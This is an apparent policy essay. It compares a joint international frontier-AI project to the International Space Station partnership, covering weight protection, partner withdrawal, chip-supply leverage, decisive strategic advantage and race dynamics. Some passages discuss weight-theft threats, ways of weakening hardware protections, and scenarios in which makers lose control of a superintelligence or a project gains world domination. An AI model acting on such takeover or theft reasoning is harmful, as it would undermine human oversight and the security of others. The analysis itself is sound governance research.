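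This would frustrate a member who collected pieces of the model over time. But it works only if running the model takes far more computing power than any one participant, or any group of conspirators, can provide. That condition would fail if one country held half of the project's chips. The design suits many small contributors better than nine governments with one dominant host.

### Hardware that keeps secrets from its owner

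Chipmakers offer a more practical form of protection, called confidential computing. It seals off part of a processor from the rest of the machine and keeps the data in that part's memory encrypted, so even the machine's administrators should be unable to read it. The chip can also produce a signed statement of which software it is running, which a member could check from abroad before releasing its share of the key.

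A small trial shows how two organisations might use such a chip without trusting each other. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that Anthropic supplied a model, and the UK's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, supplied biology questions to test it. The model and questions went into a sealed environment so that neither side could see the other's material. The test took less than two hours. But the model, GPT-2, and the questions were already public, so neither organisation had any reason to try to break in.

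A government that had seized a data centre would have reason to try to break the chips' protections, and plenty of time to do so. Thiergart and colleagues note that the makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to protect against. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the protection also depends partly on a separate processor in the same machine. Gekker and colleagues agree that today's products were not designed to withstand a long attack by a highly capable opponent.

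One proposal is a "secure weight module", a sealed device that would store the weights and do all the calculations itself. It would accept questions and return answers, have no command for reading out the weights, and erase its secrets if someone tried to open it. Some of the people who proposed it work for a company that sells AI security services, but they still expect a complete version to take several years. Firms they cite estimate that tamper resistance against states would alone take 18 months to four years to develop.

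If it worked, such a module could give members something like the control a Partner has over its laboratory. It could be designed to run only if six of the nine governments renewed their permission, so a host that seized the building would get no answers from the model. The host would still have the building, the electricity and any ordinary chips on the site, which it could use to train its own model.

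Someone also has to create and store the keys that a module uses to prove it is genuine. In today's confidential computing, the hardware's manufacturer normally does this. Nvidia, for example, is an American company, and the American government might be able to compel it to help. The members would need to agree on another arrangement before anyone made the chips.

### Using a model without having it

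The simplest way to share a model without sharing its weights is to let people send it questions over the internet. AI companies already sell this kind of access through an application programming interface, or API. Under Forethought's plan, countries outside the project that agreed not to train their own frontier models would get cheap, restricted access. The operator could refuse dangerous requests, limit how much each country used the model, and cut off any country that broke the rules.

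Poland's hospitals might be happy with this, but a government that had helped to pay for the model might not be. It would have to trust the operator not to read its questions or secretly give it a weaker model, and it could lose the service overnight. The station's Partners also relied on one another's equipment, but each had some hardware it operated itself.

An API also doesn't fully protect the weights' value, since customers can still imitate the model by training another one on its answers, which is called distillation. Gekker and colleagues suggest returning less information with each answer, adding a little random noise and watching for suspicious patterns of questions. But they consider copying through outputs an open problem for many uses of AI, and even their secure module would not solve it.

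### How safe are the weights today?

Companies have not yet had to protect a model from a government that hosts it, and they are not fully prepared for foreign spies either. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of model weight theft as of December 2025, but warned that AI data centres might be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. The absence of known thefts is only mildly reassuring, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place, so a theft could go unnoticed.

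RAND, the American research organisation behind the work on leaking methods, rates the security of weights on a scale from 1 to 5. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Level 5 should stop an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and state support. In the talk *Security*, the draft SL5 standard's lead author estimated that most leading companies were just finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts them at about level 3. It mentions reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Using a model without permission is less serious than taking its weights, but the incident shows how an outsider can get in through a trusted partner.

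The group behind the draft standard wants companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. One crude but effective measure in the draft is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. If the limit were 1 megabit per second, copying the 2-terabyte file would take about 185 days instead of 27 minutes. The connection could still carry roughly 40 pages of text a second, enough for a laboratory's researchers but not for the public of nine countries. The limit would also not stop a host government from physically removing the machines.

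Companies may be unable to reach the top security level alone. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private employers can vet their staff thoroughly enough without government help, and Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND's earlier finding that stopping theft by a determined state may be impossible without such help. An American project would naturally turn to the American government, but in an international project that is also the government the other members would most need protection from. They would want their own inspectors in the American data centres to check the guards, chips and cables, and the security services would have to let them in.

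## What stops partners from leaving?

A government that controls its own part of a project still needs a reason to stay in it. Roach, writing in May 2026, argues that the space station gave its partners one because it was "designed for codependence". Neither Russia nor the United States could run it alone, because Russia provided the thrust and the United States provided the power. Crews and ground controllers worked together every day and came to think of themselves as one team, whatever their governments were doing. Both countries had also put so much into the station that they would have lost a great deal by leaving. When the space shuttle retired, the United States bought seats on Russian spacecraft for nine years rather than give up the station.

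Roach would tie the United States and China together in the same way, through joint laboratories, shared infrastructure and data, and staff whose qualifications both countries recognise. The two governments have had a science agreement since 1979, but the version signed in December 2024 leaves out AI, universities and private companies. It is also non-binding and lasts only five years at a time, so a political change can end it. Roach calls these major design flaws and wants the two governments to correct them.

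The fate of other joint space projects supports his argument. The Wilson Center's *Cooperation in Space Can Still Bridge Differences Between U.S. and Russia* describes several ventures from the early years of the partnership. Lockheed Martin helped sell launches on Russia's Proton rocket, and American, Russian, Ukrainian and Norwegian companies launched satellites together under the name Sea Launch. Around the mid-2000s, relations cooled and the American companies left these ventures, until the station was the two countries' only reason to cooperate in space.

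Companies can leave a venture simply because it loses money, so the comparison is imperfect. But something similar happened to a government project in 2022, when ESA ended a joint Mars mission with Russia over the invasion of Ukraine while continuing to work with Russia on the ISS.

### Who supplies what

The thin air at the station's altitude slows it down, so it needs regular pushes to stay in orbit. Russia's Zvezda service module and Progress cargo ships have provided most of them. Four large gyroscopes on the American side keep the station pointing the right way, but when they reach their limit, thrusters that are also mainly Russian have to reset them. In return, American solar panels supply part of the Russian segment's electricity.

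Russia was never the only partner that could propel the station. European cargo ships helped raise its orbit until 2015, and American cargo ships have since shown that they can do so too. In 2020 SpaceX ended the American need for Russian crew transport. In 2024 NASA hired SpaceX to build the vehicle that will push the station out of orbit at the end of its life, a job that earlier plans gave to Russian ships.

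Russia has been slower to replace what it gets from the United States. It plans to build a module with its own large power supply, but the module is meant for its next station. 360.ru's *Россия подтвердила планы по запуску орбитальных модулей МКС* puts the launch in 2029.

Each segment of the station still needs the other's operators. At least one Russian and one American have to be aboard at all times, according to SpacePolicyOnline.com's *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030*. Dmitry Bakanov, the head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, said in July 2026 that neither segment could work without the other and that joint flights therefore went on despite political disagreements (Kazakov, 2026, *Баканов рассказал об уникальности полета международного экипажа МКС*).

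Russia and the United States came to depend on each other because of decisions they made in the 1990s and, in one case, because of bad luck. Russia had run Mir by itself for years, and the United States had designed Freedom without any Russian parts. The United States first had to rely on Russian spacecraft in 2003, after the shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth and NASA grounded the others.

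### After the invasions of Ukraine

Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 was the first serious political test. NASA suspended most of its contacts with the Russian government but exempted the station. That May, Dmitry Rogozin, the deputy prime minister responsible for the space industry, said Russia would refuse an American request to run the station beyond 2020. The following year Russia agreed to continue until 2024.

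Much the same happened after the full-scale invasion of February 2022. In July Roscosmos's new head, Yuri Borisov, told President Vladimir Putin that Russia would leave after 2024. But that same month Roscosmos and NASA agreed to exchange seats, with each country carrying one of the other's crew members on its spacecraft without payment. If either country had to ground its spacecraft, the other's would still bring up someone who could operate each segment. In 2023 the Russian government approved operations until 2028, according to TASS's *ISS partners decide to extend station operations until 2030*.

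Rogozin and Borisov both spoke of leaving some years later, and Russia never gave formal notice. Making such threats did Russia little harm and could help it in bargaining. Carrying one out would have left its cosmonauts with no station to fly to. The Wilson Center suggests that Moscow values cooperation with the United States in space because it helps Russia keep its formal status as a great power.

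The United States also had nowhere else to send its astronauts for long missions, which gave it good reason to put up with its partners. This may explain the partnership's survival better than the thrusters and solar panels do. American dependence on Russian equipment fell after 2020 and political relations became far worse, but the two agencies kept renewing the seat exchange.

By the same reasoning, some members of an AI project would lose more by leaving than others. If Canada left, it would have no comparable model of its own and would probably go back to buying access to an American one. If China left, it would go back to relying on its own companies, which are already close to the frontier.

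### The leaking module

Mutual dependence also means a partner cannot escape the other's faults. Russia's Zvezda module has leaked air since at least 2019. The leaks come from a small chamber between the module and the port where cargo ships dock, and Russian crews have repeatedly found and sealed cracks there. NASA told Congress in March 2026 that the leaks had stopped, but they soon returned.

In June NASA and Roscosmos disagreed over how to repair the cracks. The South China Morning Post's *Astronauts take shelter as air leaks worsen on International Space Station* (2026) reported that NASA ordered preparations for an evacuation. Five of the seven people aboard took shelter in an American spacecraft while the other two got ready for extensive repairs. Roscosmos then decided to apply more sealant instead. The agencies still disagree about how dangerous the leaks are, according to SpacePolicyOnline.com.

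In October the launch analyst Georgy Trishkin, citing his own sources, said that NASA had pressed Roscosmos into closing off Zvezda's transfer chamber. Cargo ships would still dock there to adjust the station's orbit, but the crew would no longer open the hatch to unload them (The Insider, *«Роскосмос» законсервирует переходную камеру на модуле «Звезда»*). On 29 October Bakanov said that Roscosmos would not mothball Zvezda and that work would continue as before (RIA Novosti, *Баканов рассказал о судьбе модуля "Звезда" на МКС*, 2026). He was talking about the whole module, so both statements could be true.

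NASA could shelter its crew and argue, but Russia owned the module and carried out the repairs. The other members of an AI project would be in a similar position if one member ran a data centre with poor security, since a theft there would expose the weights that all of them had paid for.

### When the station will end

By 2023, every partner except Russia had settled on operating the station until 2030. In the summer of 2025, Bakanov was still saying that the partners would operate it only until 2028 and then begin to bring it down. On 14 July 2026, after meeting NASA's administrator Jared Isaacman at the Baikonur launch site, Bakanov announced that Russia would stay and keep exchanging seats until 2030. NASA confirmed his account.

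According to Interfax's *Продление работы МКС не повлияет на сроки развертывания Российской орбитальной станции*, Bakanov later told the Russian prime minister that the Americans had asked for the two extra years and that Russia had agreed. The two countries have also drawn up a joint plan to end the station's flights in late 2030.

The station's retirement date could still change. In March a US Senate committee approved a bill that would keep the station flying until 30 September 2032 and stop NASA from winding it down before a commercial replacement is ready. The committee mainly worried that China, which has had its own station since 2021, would otherwise be ahead in low Earth orbit (Space.com's *Congress wants the International Space Station to keep flying until 2032*). The bill would still have to become law, and the other Partners would have to agree. On 9 October, NASA asked companies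 to propose new stations, according to KWBU's *NASA is decommissioning the ISS* (2026).

After 2030 the United States expects to rent space on commercial stations, while Russia plans a national one. The Moscow Times reported in *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026) that Isaacman and Bakanov have discussed common technical standards for future stations. Common standards would let the two countries' spacecraft work together, but would not make either country need the other. The partnership seems likely to last about as long as the ISS, which requires it.

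AI hardware has a much shorter life than the station's. Zarya, the station's first module, has been in orbit since 1998, whereas a data centre needs new chips every few years to stay competitive. Members of an AI project would have to decide each time whether to pay for the new chips, and each decision would be a convenient moment to leave.

### What the treaty allows

The station's treaty, the IGA, does little to stop Partners from leaving. Article 28 lets a government leave at any time with one year's written notice, without giving a reason or paying a penalty. The Partners must try to agree on the terms of its departure during that year, but it can leave even if they fail. If a European state leaves, the other European states are still bound by their obligations.

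The waiver of claims survives a government's departure, as do the rules that protect technical data.

The IGA requires Canada to hand over its robotic equipment if it withdraws, but it has no similar rule for Russia, even though the station would have been harder to run without Russia's Zvezda module. Russia could therefore have given notice in 2022, legally withdrawn a year later, and kept ownership of its modules.

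A government can also let its contribution shrink without leaving, since it promises only its best efforts to find the money and could blame its parliament for the shortfall. The IGA's negotiators probably could not have got a much stronger commitment from governments whose budgets depend on yearly votes. The commitment they got worked because partners had other reasons to stay.

### What a departing partner keeps

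One reason partners stay is that a station module is worth very little alone. If Japan detached its laboratory, the module wouldn't have enough power, cooling or thrust, and Japan would still need a way to get people to it. Economists call such an asset relationship-specific, meaning that it loses most of its value outside the partnership it was built for. Such investments discourage partners from leaving, as Roach's argument about break-up costs implies.

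A module can be useful elsewhere if its owner has planned for that from the beginning. Axiom Space, an American company, intends to attach modules to the ISS and later detach them to form its own station. Russia has a similar plan. Its new modules would first dock with the ISS for checks, according to Kommersant's *«Роскосмос»: работа МКС не повлияет на запуск Российской орбитальной станции*, and then separate once the ISS had sunk to about 300 kilometres (RIA Novosti's *Модули РОС будут отделены от МКС после затопления станции* (2026)). Russia can leave with something valuable because it spent years preparing its next station, for which it chose the same orbital inclination as the ISS.

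A member of an AI project would need much less preparation to leave. A data centre in Canada could switch from the project's work to a Canadian company's within days, because its chips can run almost any model. The table compares what a departing partner might take with it.

| What it takes | Value to the departing partner | What the others lose |
|---|---|---|
| A station laboratory | Very little, unless it has another station | The laboratory |
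| A data centre on its territory | Almost as much as before | Some computing power |
| A full copy of the weights | High at first, then falling | Exclusive use of the model |
| One share of a split key | None by itself | Nothing, if enough other holders stay |
| Its researchers' knowledge | High, and useful for future models | The researchers |

Two things limit what a departing government gains by taking the model weights. It needs chips to run them, and with only a few it could serve one ministry but not a whole economy. The weights also become outdated, because the computing used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year. A year after leaving, the government might have a model trained with a fifth of the computing used for the newest one.

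Members have some reason to stay because a model they copy and take with them will become outdated. Suppose, for illustration, that a copied model is as useful as membership for the first six months, half as useful for the next six, and continues to halve in usefulness every six months. All its future use would then add up to one year of membership. A government that expected the project to keep producing better models for ten years would lose a great deal by leaving with today's.

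The prospect of being left with an outdated model deters partners from leaving only while the project keeps improving its models quickly, and one of the main arguments for an international project is that it could slow down. Brundage hopes it could take its time over safety, and Forethought wants it to be able to pause for months at a critical point. During a pause, a copy of the latest model would stay up to date, so a government that disliked the pause could leave with one, resume training and overtake the partners that had stopped.

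A departing government could also keep its copy of the model up to date by training it further, which would cost far less than starting again. If it thought the current model was already enough to dominate the other partners, it would not care about the next one.

A partner's departure from an AI project would also do less damage to the remaining partners. If Russia had removed its thrusters from the station, the Americans would have needed to replace them urgently. An AI project that lost one member's data centre could carry on more slowly, so no ordinary member could pressure the others by threatening to leave.

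### Chips in place of thrusters

Chip suppliers are an exception. No country makes the best AI chips by itself. American companies such as Nvidia design them, and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. South Korean companies produce most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and Japanese companies supply much of the silicon and the light-sensitive coatings. ASML depends on German mirrors and on a light source made in California, so the United States and ASML could each hurt the other.

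The chip supply chain is the closest match to the station's mutual dependence, because each country provides something that the others would struggle to replace. Forethought chooses the four founding members from outside the Five Eyes for their role in this supply chain. In return for sharing control, the United States might get first access to new chips, guaranteed deliveries and help in persuading ASML and TSMC to expand. The suppliers might also agree to sell their best chips only to the project.

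Forethought thinks the suppliers' threats would not have to be very believable, because the United States would still make most of the project's decisions and so would give up little by agreeing. The argument is reasonable, but it works best for a project in which the United States has to concede little. A supplier that wanted a veto over how the American military used the model would have to make a much stronger threat.

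Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding members because its absence might make it easier for China to take part, though Taiwan could apply to join later. Taiwan's government would therefore have no founding vote, even though the project would depend most on Taiwan's chip factories.

Cutting off chips would work much more slowly than cutting off power to a space station. Chipmaking machines that ASML had already delivered would keep working until they needed parts or repairs, and existing data centres would keep running. The United States would lose future growth in computing power. If it could not expand while a rival that started level kept growing fivefold a year, it would have a fifth of the rival's computing power after one year and a twenty-fifth after two. But the only plausible rival is China, which also has trouble getting advanced chips, so the gap might widen more slowly.

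Suppliers could do serious harm over a year or two, but very little in a month. The threat of this harm might be enough to settle an argument about dividing computing time, but it would be little use against a partner that had seized the data centres and expected to win within weeks.

The suppliers would also hurt themselves by cutting off sales. American companies are TSMC's biggest customers, and a Dutch government that stopped ASML from selling to America's suppliers would damage the most valuable company in the Netherlands. Similarly, a station Partner that switched off its equipment would have put its own crew in danger. Threats are less believable when carrying them out would hurt the partner making them, but quarrels are also less likely to end in a cutoff.

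How long the leverage lasts depends on the supplier. TSMC already makes advanced chips in Arizona, and the more it makes there, the less the United States needs factories in Taiwan. ASML's position looks stronger. Turning extreme ultraviolet lithography into a product took about two decades, and no other company sells the machines. A competitor with unlimited money might do it faster, perhaps with help from AI, but the Dutch hold on lithography will probably last into the 2030s.

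Almost none of this applies to China. The chip supply chain ties the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to the United States, and the same governments use it to keep China out. American and Dutch rules stop ASML from selling China its best machines. In the station partnership, each side kept supplying what the other needed, but in AI the United States is withholding what China needs, and China is learning to do without it.

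China has leverage of its own because it refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and some chipmaking equipment. It restricted their export in 2025. But these restrictions affect American industry in general, with or without a joint AI project, and the United States is looking for other sources. Both governments are trying to depend less on each other, which makes them poor candidates for a project designed to increase their mutual dependence.

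### Roach's critics and his reply

A reader responding to Roach liked the comparison with the station but doubted that it could still work between the United States and China. The station was a bounded scientific and engineering project with high sunk costs and a clear division of tasks, whereas AI is also a platform for industry, a military capability and a source of economic power. The two countries' old scientific relationship dated from a time when China mostly received technology. The reader argued that the United States now increasingly needs Chinese scientists, data and factories, but that its politicians treat this need as a security risk.

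The reader expected two technology systems that would overlap in places, and sorted technologies by how much the countries could share. Advanced chips and the computing for frontier AI would separate almost completely, while basic science, public health and climate research could remain partly shared. The countries would compete in ordinary uses of AI, much as in electric cars, and stay connected through less official channels such as published papers and open AI models.

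Roach replied that technology was "certainly not homogeneous". He was not sure he agreed with where the reader had put each technology, but he thought it made sense to rank technologies by how suitable they were for cooperation. He did not argue that frontier AI belonged in a more open group.

If that reply is right that technologies differ, the station's success is evidence mainly about projects that resemble it, such as a fusion reactor, where governments contribute large pieces of equipment that are of little use elsewhere. A frontier model lacks the features that Roach thinks made the station last. A partner can run the model without the others' equipment, and a government that already has its own chips and researchers loses little by leaving.

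Another reader asked why China would want to join at all. China might believe that it was moving ahead and that the Americans could not contribute their share, and it would then have little reason to "throw a rope to a competitor who seeks to contain you". Roach's own essay gives this view some support, as it opens with an Australian think tank's ranking that puts China first in 66 of 74 important technologies.

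## What if one partner could gain a decisive advantage?

A government that expects to win the AI race may stay out of a joint project because it hopes to gain power over everyone else. No partner could have gained that kind of power from the space station. If Russia had detached its modules in 2022, it might have ruined the station, but Canada and Japan would have been as independent as before.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An actor has one if its lead in technology and other resources is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) uses the same definition and suggests that such an actor might automate nearly all of its economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other countries without bloodshed and sabotage their AI projects. Forethought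 admits that this is speculative.

A country could also have such an advantage and not use it. According to *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's online summary of Bostrom's chapter, Bostrom thought the United States was in this position just after the Second World War, when only it had atomic bombs, but the costs of a war of conquest were too high. That example is doubtful because, as one participant pointed out in an online discussion of the chapter (KatjaGrace, *Superintelligence 7*, 2014), the Soviet Union had recovered from far worse losses in 1941 and 1942 than a few bombs could have caused.

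### How a small lead could grow

The leading AI companies are close together in capability, so one of them could gain a decisive advantage only if something widened the gap. The cause usually proposed is using AI to do AI research. A company uses its model to write code, run experiments and suggest improvements, and the improved model then does the same work faster. If each improvement shortens the wait for the next, progress keeps accelerating, which researchers call an intelligence explosion.

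Some invented figures show how this could turn a short lead into a large one. Suppose two countries follow the same path, with one three months behind the other. If AI capability doubles every 12 months, the leader is always 19% ahead. But suppose the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes six, the third takes three, and so on:

| Month | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Leader's advantage |
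|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.2 times |
| 18 | 4 | 2.8 | 1.4 times |
| 21 | 8 | 4 | 2 times |
| 22.5 | 16 | 5.7 | 2.8 times |
| 23.25 | 32 | 6.7 | 4.8 times |

The follower speeds up too and is never more than three months behind, yet by the end the leader's AI is nearly five times as capable as the follower's. If the pattern continued, the leader's capability would become infinite at month 24, which is impossible, so something would have to slow it earlier, perhaps a shortage of chips or the time needed for experiments. If the slowdown came at month 18, the leader would have gained very little.

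Forethought expects the size of the advantage to depend on how fast AI improves, how long rapid improvement lasts, and how much of it the project can achieve without outside help. A project that had to keep buying Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chips would give other countries time to react.

In the 2014 discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano calculated that a small team with a billion-dollar budget would still produce only a modest share of the world's output even if it became 10,000 times as productive. He also thought a company with a dominant economic position was more likely to have its property seized than to conquer anyone. In his view, a decisive advantage would require a very fast jump in ability, especially one that surprised most of the world.

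### Promises that a stronger partner might break

Governments judge an agreement partly by what it does for the other side, which political scientists call a concern about relative gains. If a joint model made both China and the United States richer but strengthened the American armed forces more than China's, China might refuse to take part. The station's Partners had little reason for this concern. The United States had by far the largest share of the laboratory space, but it could not use that space to threaten Japan.

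An agreement can also fail because of a commitment problem, where one side cannot credibly promise to keep the agreement once its power has grown. An American president might sincerely promise to share control of a future AI system. But if the system made the United States stronger than all its partners together, nobody could force a later president to keep the promise, and the partners know this before they sign. Forethought makes a similar point about the project as a whole, which could give power back to other countries, for example by publishing its model, but only voluntarily.

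Two games with invented payoffs show how much difference this makes. In the first game, two partners choose each year whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 a year as long as both do. A partner that cheats gets 4 that year, but cooperation then ends and each partner gets 1 a year from then on. Governments usually care less about later years, so let each year count *w* times as much as the year before it. Permanent cooperation is then worth

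3 + 3*w* + 3*w*<sup>2</sup> + … = 3/(1 − *w*)

and cheating immediately is worth

4 + *w*/(1 − *w*).

Cooperation is at least as good as cheating whenever *w* is one third or more. With *w* at 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and cheating 13. The space station was a game of this kind, because Russia would have gone years without a station if it had left.

In the second game, a successful defection ends the game. Cooperation is still worth 30. A partner that tries to seize control gets 100 in total if it succeeds. If it fails, it gets 10, the same as receiving 1 a year from then on. When its chance of success is *p*, the attempt is worth

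100*p* + 10(1 − *p*),

which is more than 30 once *p* passes two ninths, or about 22%.

Patience helps in the first game but may not help in the second, because the gains from victory also last. If the 100 stands for 10 a year forever, the attempt is still worth making when its chance of success is above 22%, however much the government cares about the future. Harsher punishment helps only a little, since even if failure were worth nothing, that threshold would rise only to 30%. Good monitoring helps more. If it cut the chance of success from 30% to 10%, the value of the attempt would fall from 37 to 19.

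The result depends most on how much victory is worth. A government that saw no appeal in ruling the world, or expected to destroy much of it in the attempt, might value victory at only 40. It would then need a 67% chance of success. Much of the disagreement about joint AI projects is over whether victory is worth closer to 100 or 40, and whether anyone could achieve it.

### A laboratory owned by both rivals

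Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, think that the United States and China could keep either country from gaining a decisive advantage by sharing their best models. A model costs almost nothing to copy, so the country that is behind could catch up at once. Goldstein and Salib prefer sharing to disarmament because a country that gives up frontier AI also gives up new medicines and economic growth, whereas one that gives up missiles can spend the money on other things, such as schools.

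A promise to share would not be enough, because a country could hand over an inferior model and keep a better one. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose merging a leading American company with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would direct their AI investment to the joint laboratory. Each country would receive its own version of the same base model, adjusted to its politics and values.

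Models are easy to copy, which makes them hard to protect but in this case would put the two countries on an equal footing. They would stay equal only if the joint laboratory remained the best in the world, neither country secretly had a better model, and they split the inference compute (the chips that run the model) roughly equally.

Keeping the laboratory ahead would be expensive, since private companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. A merger of one company from each country would leave the other companies free to compete. If Google or Anthropic overtook the joint laboratory, the United States would again have a model that China lacked. The two governments could try to bring the other companies in or hold them back, but they might also slow down their own laboratory. Forethought sees this risk even in a project among friendly countries.

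If one country secretly set up a rival team, that team could start with a copy of the joint laboratory's latest model, which both countries would have, and would need to improve it only a little to take the lead. The separate national versions would help hide its work, because adjusting a model to local values takes the same skills and chips as making it more capable. Goldstein and Salib respond that the joint laboratory would have most of the talent and computing power. That might keep a hidden team from getting far, but each country would want to count the other's chips to be sure.

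The authors call the equal division of inference compute perhaps their most ambitious condition. They observe that a country with 10,000 times fewer copies of a model than its rival would gain little from having it. Smaller gaps would also matter if the copies did AI research. Suppose American chips could run 500,000 AI researchers and Chinese chips could run 100,000. Both countries would have the same model, but the United States could do five times as much research to produce a better one. To prevent this, it would have to supply China with chips or leave many of its own unused. In November 2026, it instead tightened its export limits.

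If small leads stayed small, none of these conditions would have to hold exactly. China could probably tolerate being a little behind or having somewhat fewer chips, but it would also have less need for a joint laboratory. If small leads grew rapidly, both countries would need the laboratory much more and would have to enforce its conditions almost perfectly.

### A project that becomes a government

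Forethought would rather share a decisive advantage among many governments than try to prevent one. It argues that if developers know how to make an AGI do what they intend, the project's governing board would probably have the last word on its instructions. If the AGI then led to an intelligence explosion, the board could become a world government in practice.

A private company is the least likely to gain a decisive advantage, because its own government could take it over first. A national project would be harder to stop, but other countries might obtain the model's weights by threatening war or refusing to supply chipmaking equipment. A project run by several governments would be harder still to stop, since it would have more military power and might include the whole chip supply chain. A joint project that protects its members from one another would therefore leave other countries more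 exposed.

Forethought tentatively suggests several ways to reduce the danger. Democracies should run the project together, so that if one became authoritarian the others could oppose it. Their governing agreement should be temporary. Each country's votes should have a fixed weight, because a country that could create millions of digital citizens might otherwise outvote everyone else. Countries outside the project should receive large benefits and credible assurances that the members will respect their sovereignty.

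Such assurances would be hard to believe. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* says the project should have at least a short monopoly on AGI. If China were excluded, it would see that monopoly as the threat the assurances were meant to remove. China lost little when the United States kept it out of the space station, but it would have much more reason to stop an AI project that excluded it. Forethought acknowledges that outsiders might steal the weights, cut corners on safety or attack the data centres.

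Members would also have reason to fear one another. The 2020 summary quotes Bostrom's warning that people who are about to seize power together have to worry about "being overthrown by some smaller coalition of insiders". Forethought's design makes it harder for one government to seize power, but six of its nine founding members could still decide to leave out the other three.

### The case that racing defeats itself

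In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the case for the United States going ahead alone. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he says he thinks whoever leads in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, will have a decisive military advantage. He acknowledges that this is not true of every military technology, and that a country can fall behind in one or two, such as hypersonic missiles, and still maintain the balance of power.

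*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts for the sake of argument that AI could give one country a decisive advantage, and argues that a country that believes this should not race. If the Chinese government thought an American project was about to give the United States that advantage, it might attack the project before it finished. If China could steal the model's weights instead, the United States would lose the lead it was racing for. In either case, the race would make the United States less safe. The paper also cites a war game about an AI race in which countries that were behind regularly turned to military action.

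The race would be dangerous for the winner too. AI able to defeat every army would be a disaster if its makers lost control of it, and the rapid progress needed to get so far ahead would leave them little time to learn how to control it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have as much power over Americans as over foreigners, which would defeat the purpose of protecting democracy.

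Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a government puts the chance that its rival will hold back at *p*. Holding back has an expected payoff of 10*p* and racing has one of 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so the government should hold back even if *p* is as low as one ninth.

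This is much more hopeful than the game in which victory was worth 100, because Katzke and Futerman value victory at only 2. They have good reasons for a low number, but a president who was confident in his engineers and unworried about his own power would choose a higher one. Another of their examples shows how easily restraint can fail. The United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers a Chinese superintelligence just as bad as losing control of its own, so it builds one because a 10% risk is better than a 20% risk.

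Verification could lower that 20%. Katzke and Futerman think it could work fairly well, though not perfectly, because the largest data centres are hard to hide. They concede that a project would be easier to hide if developers could train a superintelligence across many smaller sites. Methods for training across several sites have improved since they wrote.

Their argument also doesn't fit the space station model well, because they want governments to agree not to build superintelligence, and two countries can do that without building anything together. Joint work would mainly help each country check on the other.

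### Would the winner really dominate?

In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon doubts that there is a decisive advantage to gain, because nuclear weapons would protect a country even from an enemy with far better AI. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. The weaker country can outbid the stronger one if it cares more about the outcome.

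To escape nuclear retaliation, the country with better AI would have to destroy all its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or stop every one of them from arriving. A surprise attack would need thousands of things to go right, and nobody could rehearse it realistically. The enemy could add decoys, move its submarines or even hide bombs in the attacker's cities. Even with a brilliant drone design, the attacker would still need a factory and time to build the drones.

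Fearon concedes that AI could help a country seize less important territory. He has no answer to an AI system that could control the minds of enemy commanders, but he thinks assuming powers like that makes useful discussion impossible. He adds that if AI could become that powerful, racing to build it would make little sense, because people could not safely trust even their own leaders with it.

His argument is more reassuring for partners with nuclear weapons. China has them, so it could resist an American takeover even after losing the AI race. But of the nine founding members in Forethought's plan, only the United States and the United Kingdom have nuclear weapons of their own. Canada, Japan and Germany depend on American ones, which are no protection against the United States. The allies are the most likely to join, but they would have the least protection from the United States, which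 is the partner most likely to get ahead.

Fearon may be right about the technology, but a war could still happen. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, points out that governments act on what they believe. A country could attack its rival's data centres because it feared a decisive advantage that was never possible. The station's negotiators didn't have this problem, because no government thought a laboratory in orbit could disarm it.

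### Are leads growing?

AI companies' own figures suggest that AI does a growing share of AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its Claude models led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and a model can lead a piece of work without having an important idea.

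OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still choose what to work on. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

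*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports an outside test that was less encouraging for the companies. AI agents received research questions from two unpublished papers and did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both sets of results. Two cases are too few to settle much, but they suggest that a company could automate a great deal of its programming and still have to wait for people to judge what was worth doing.

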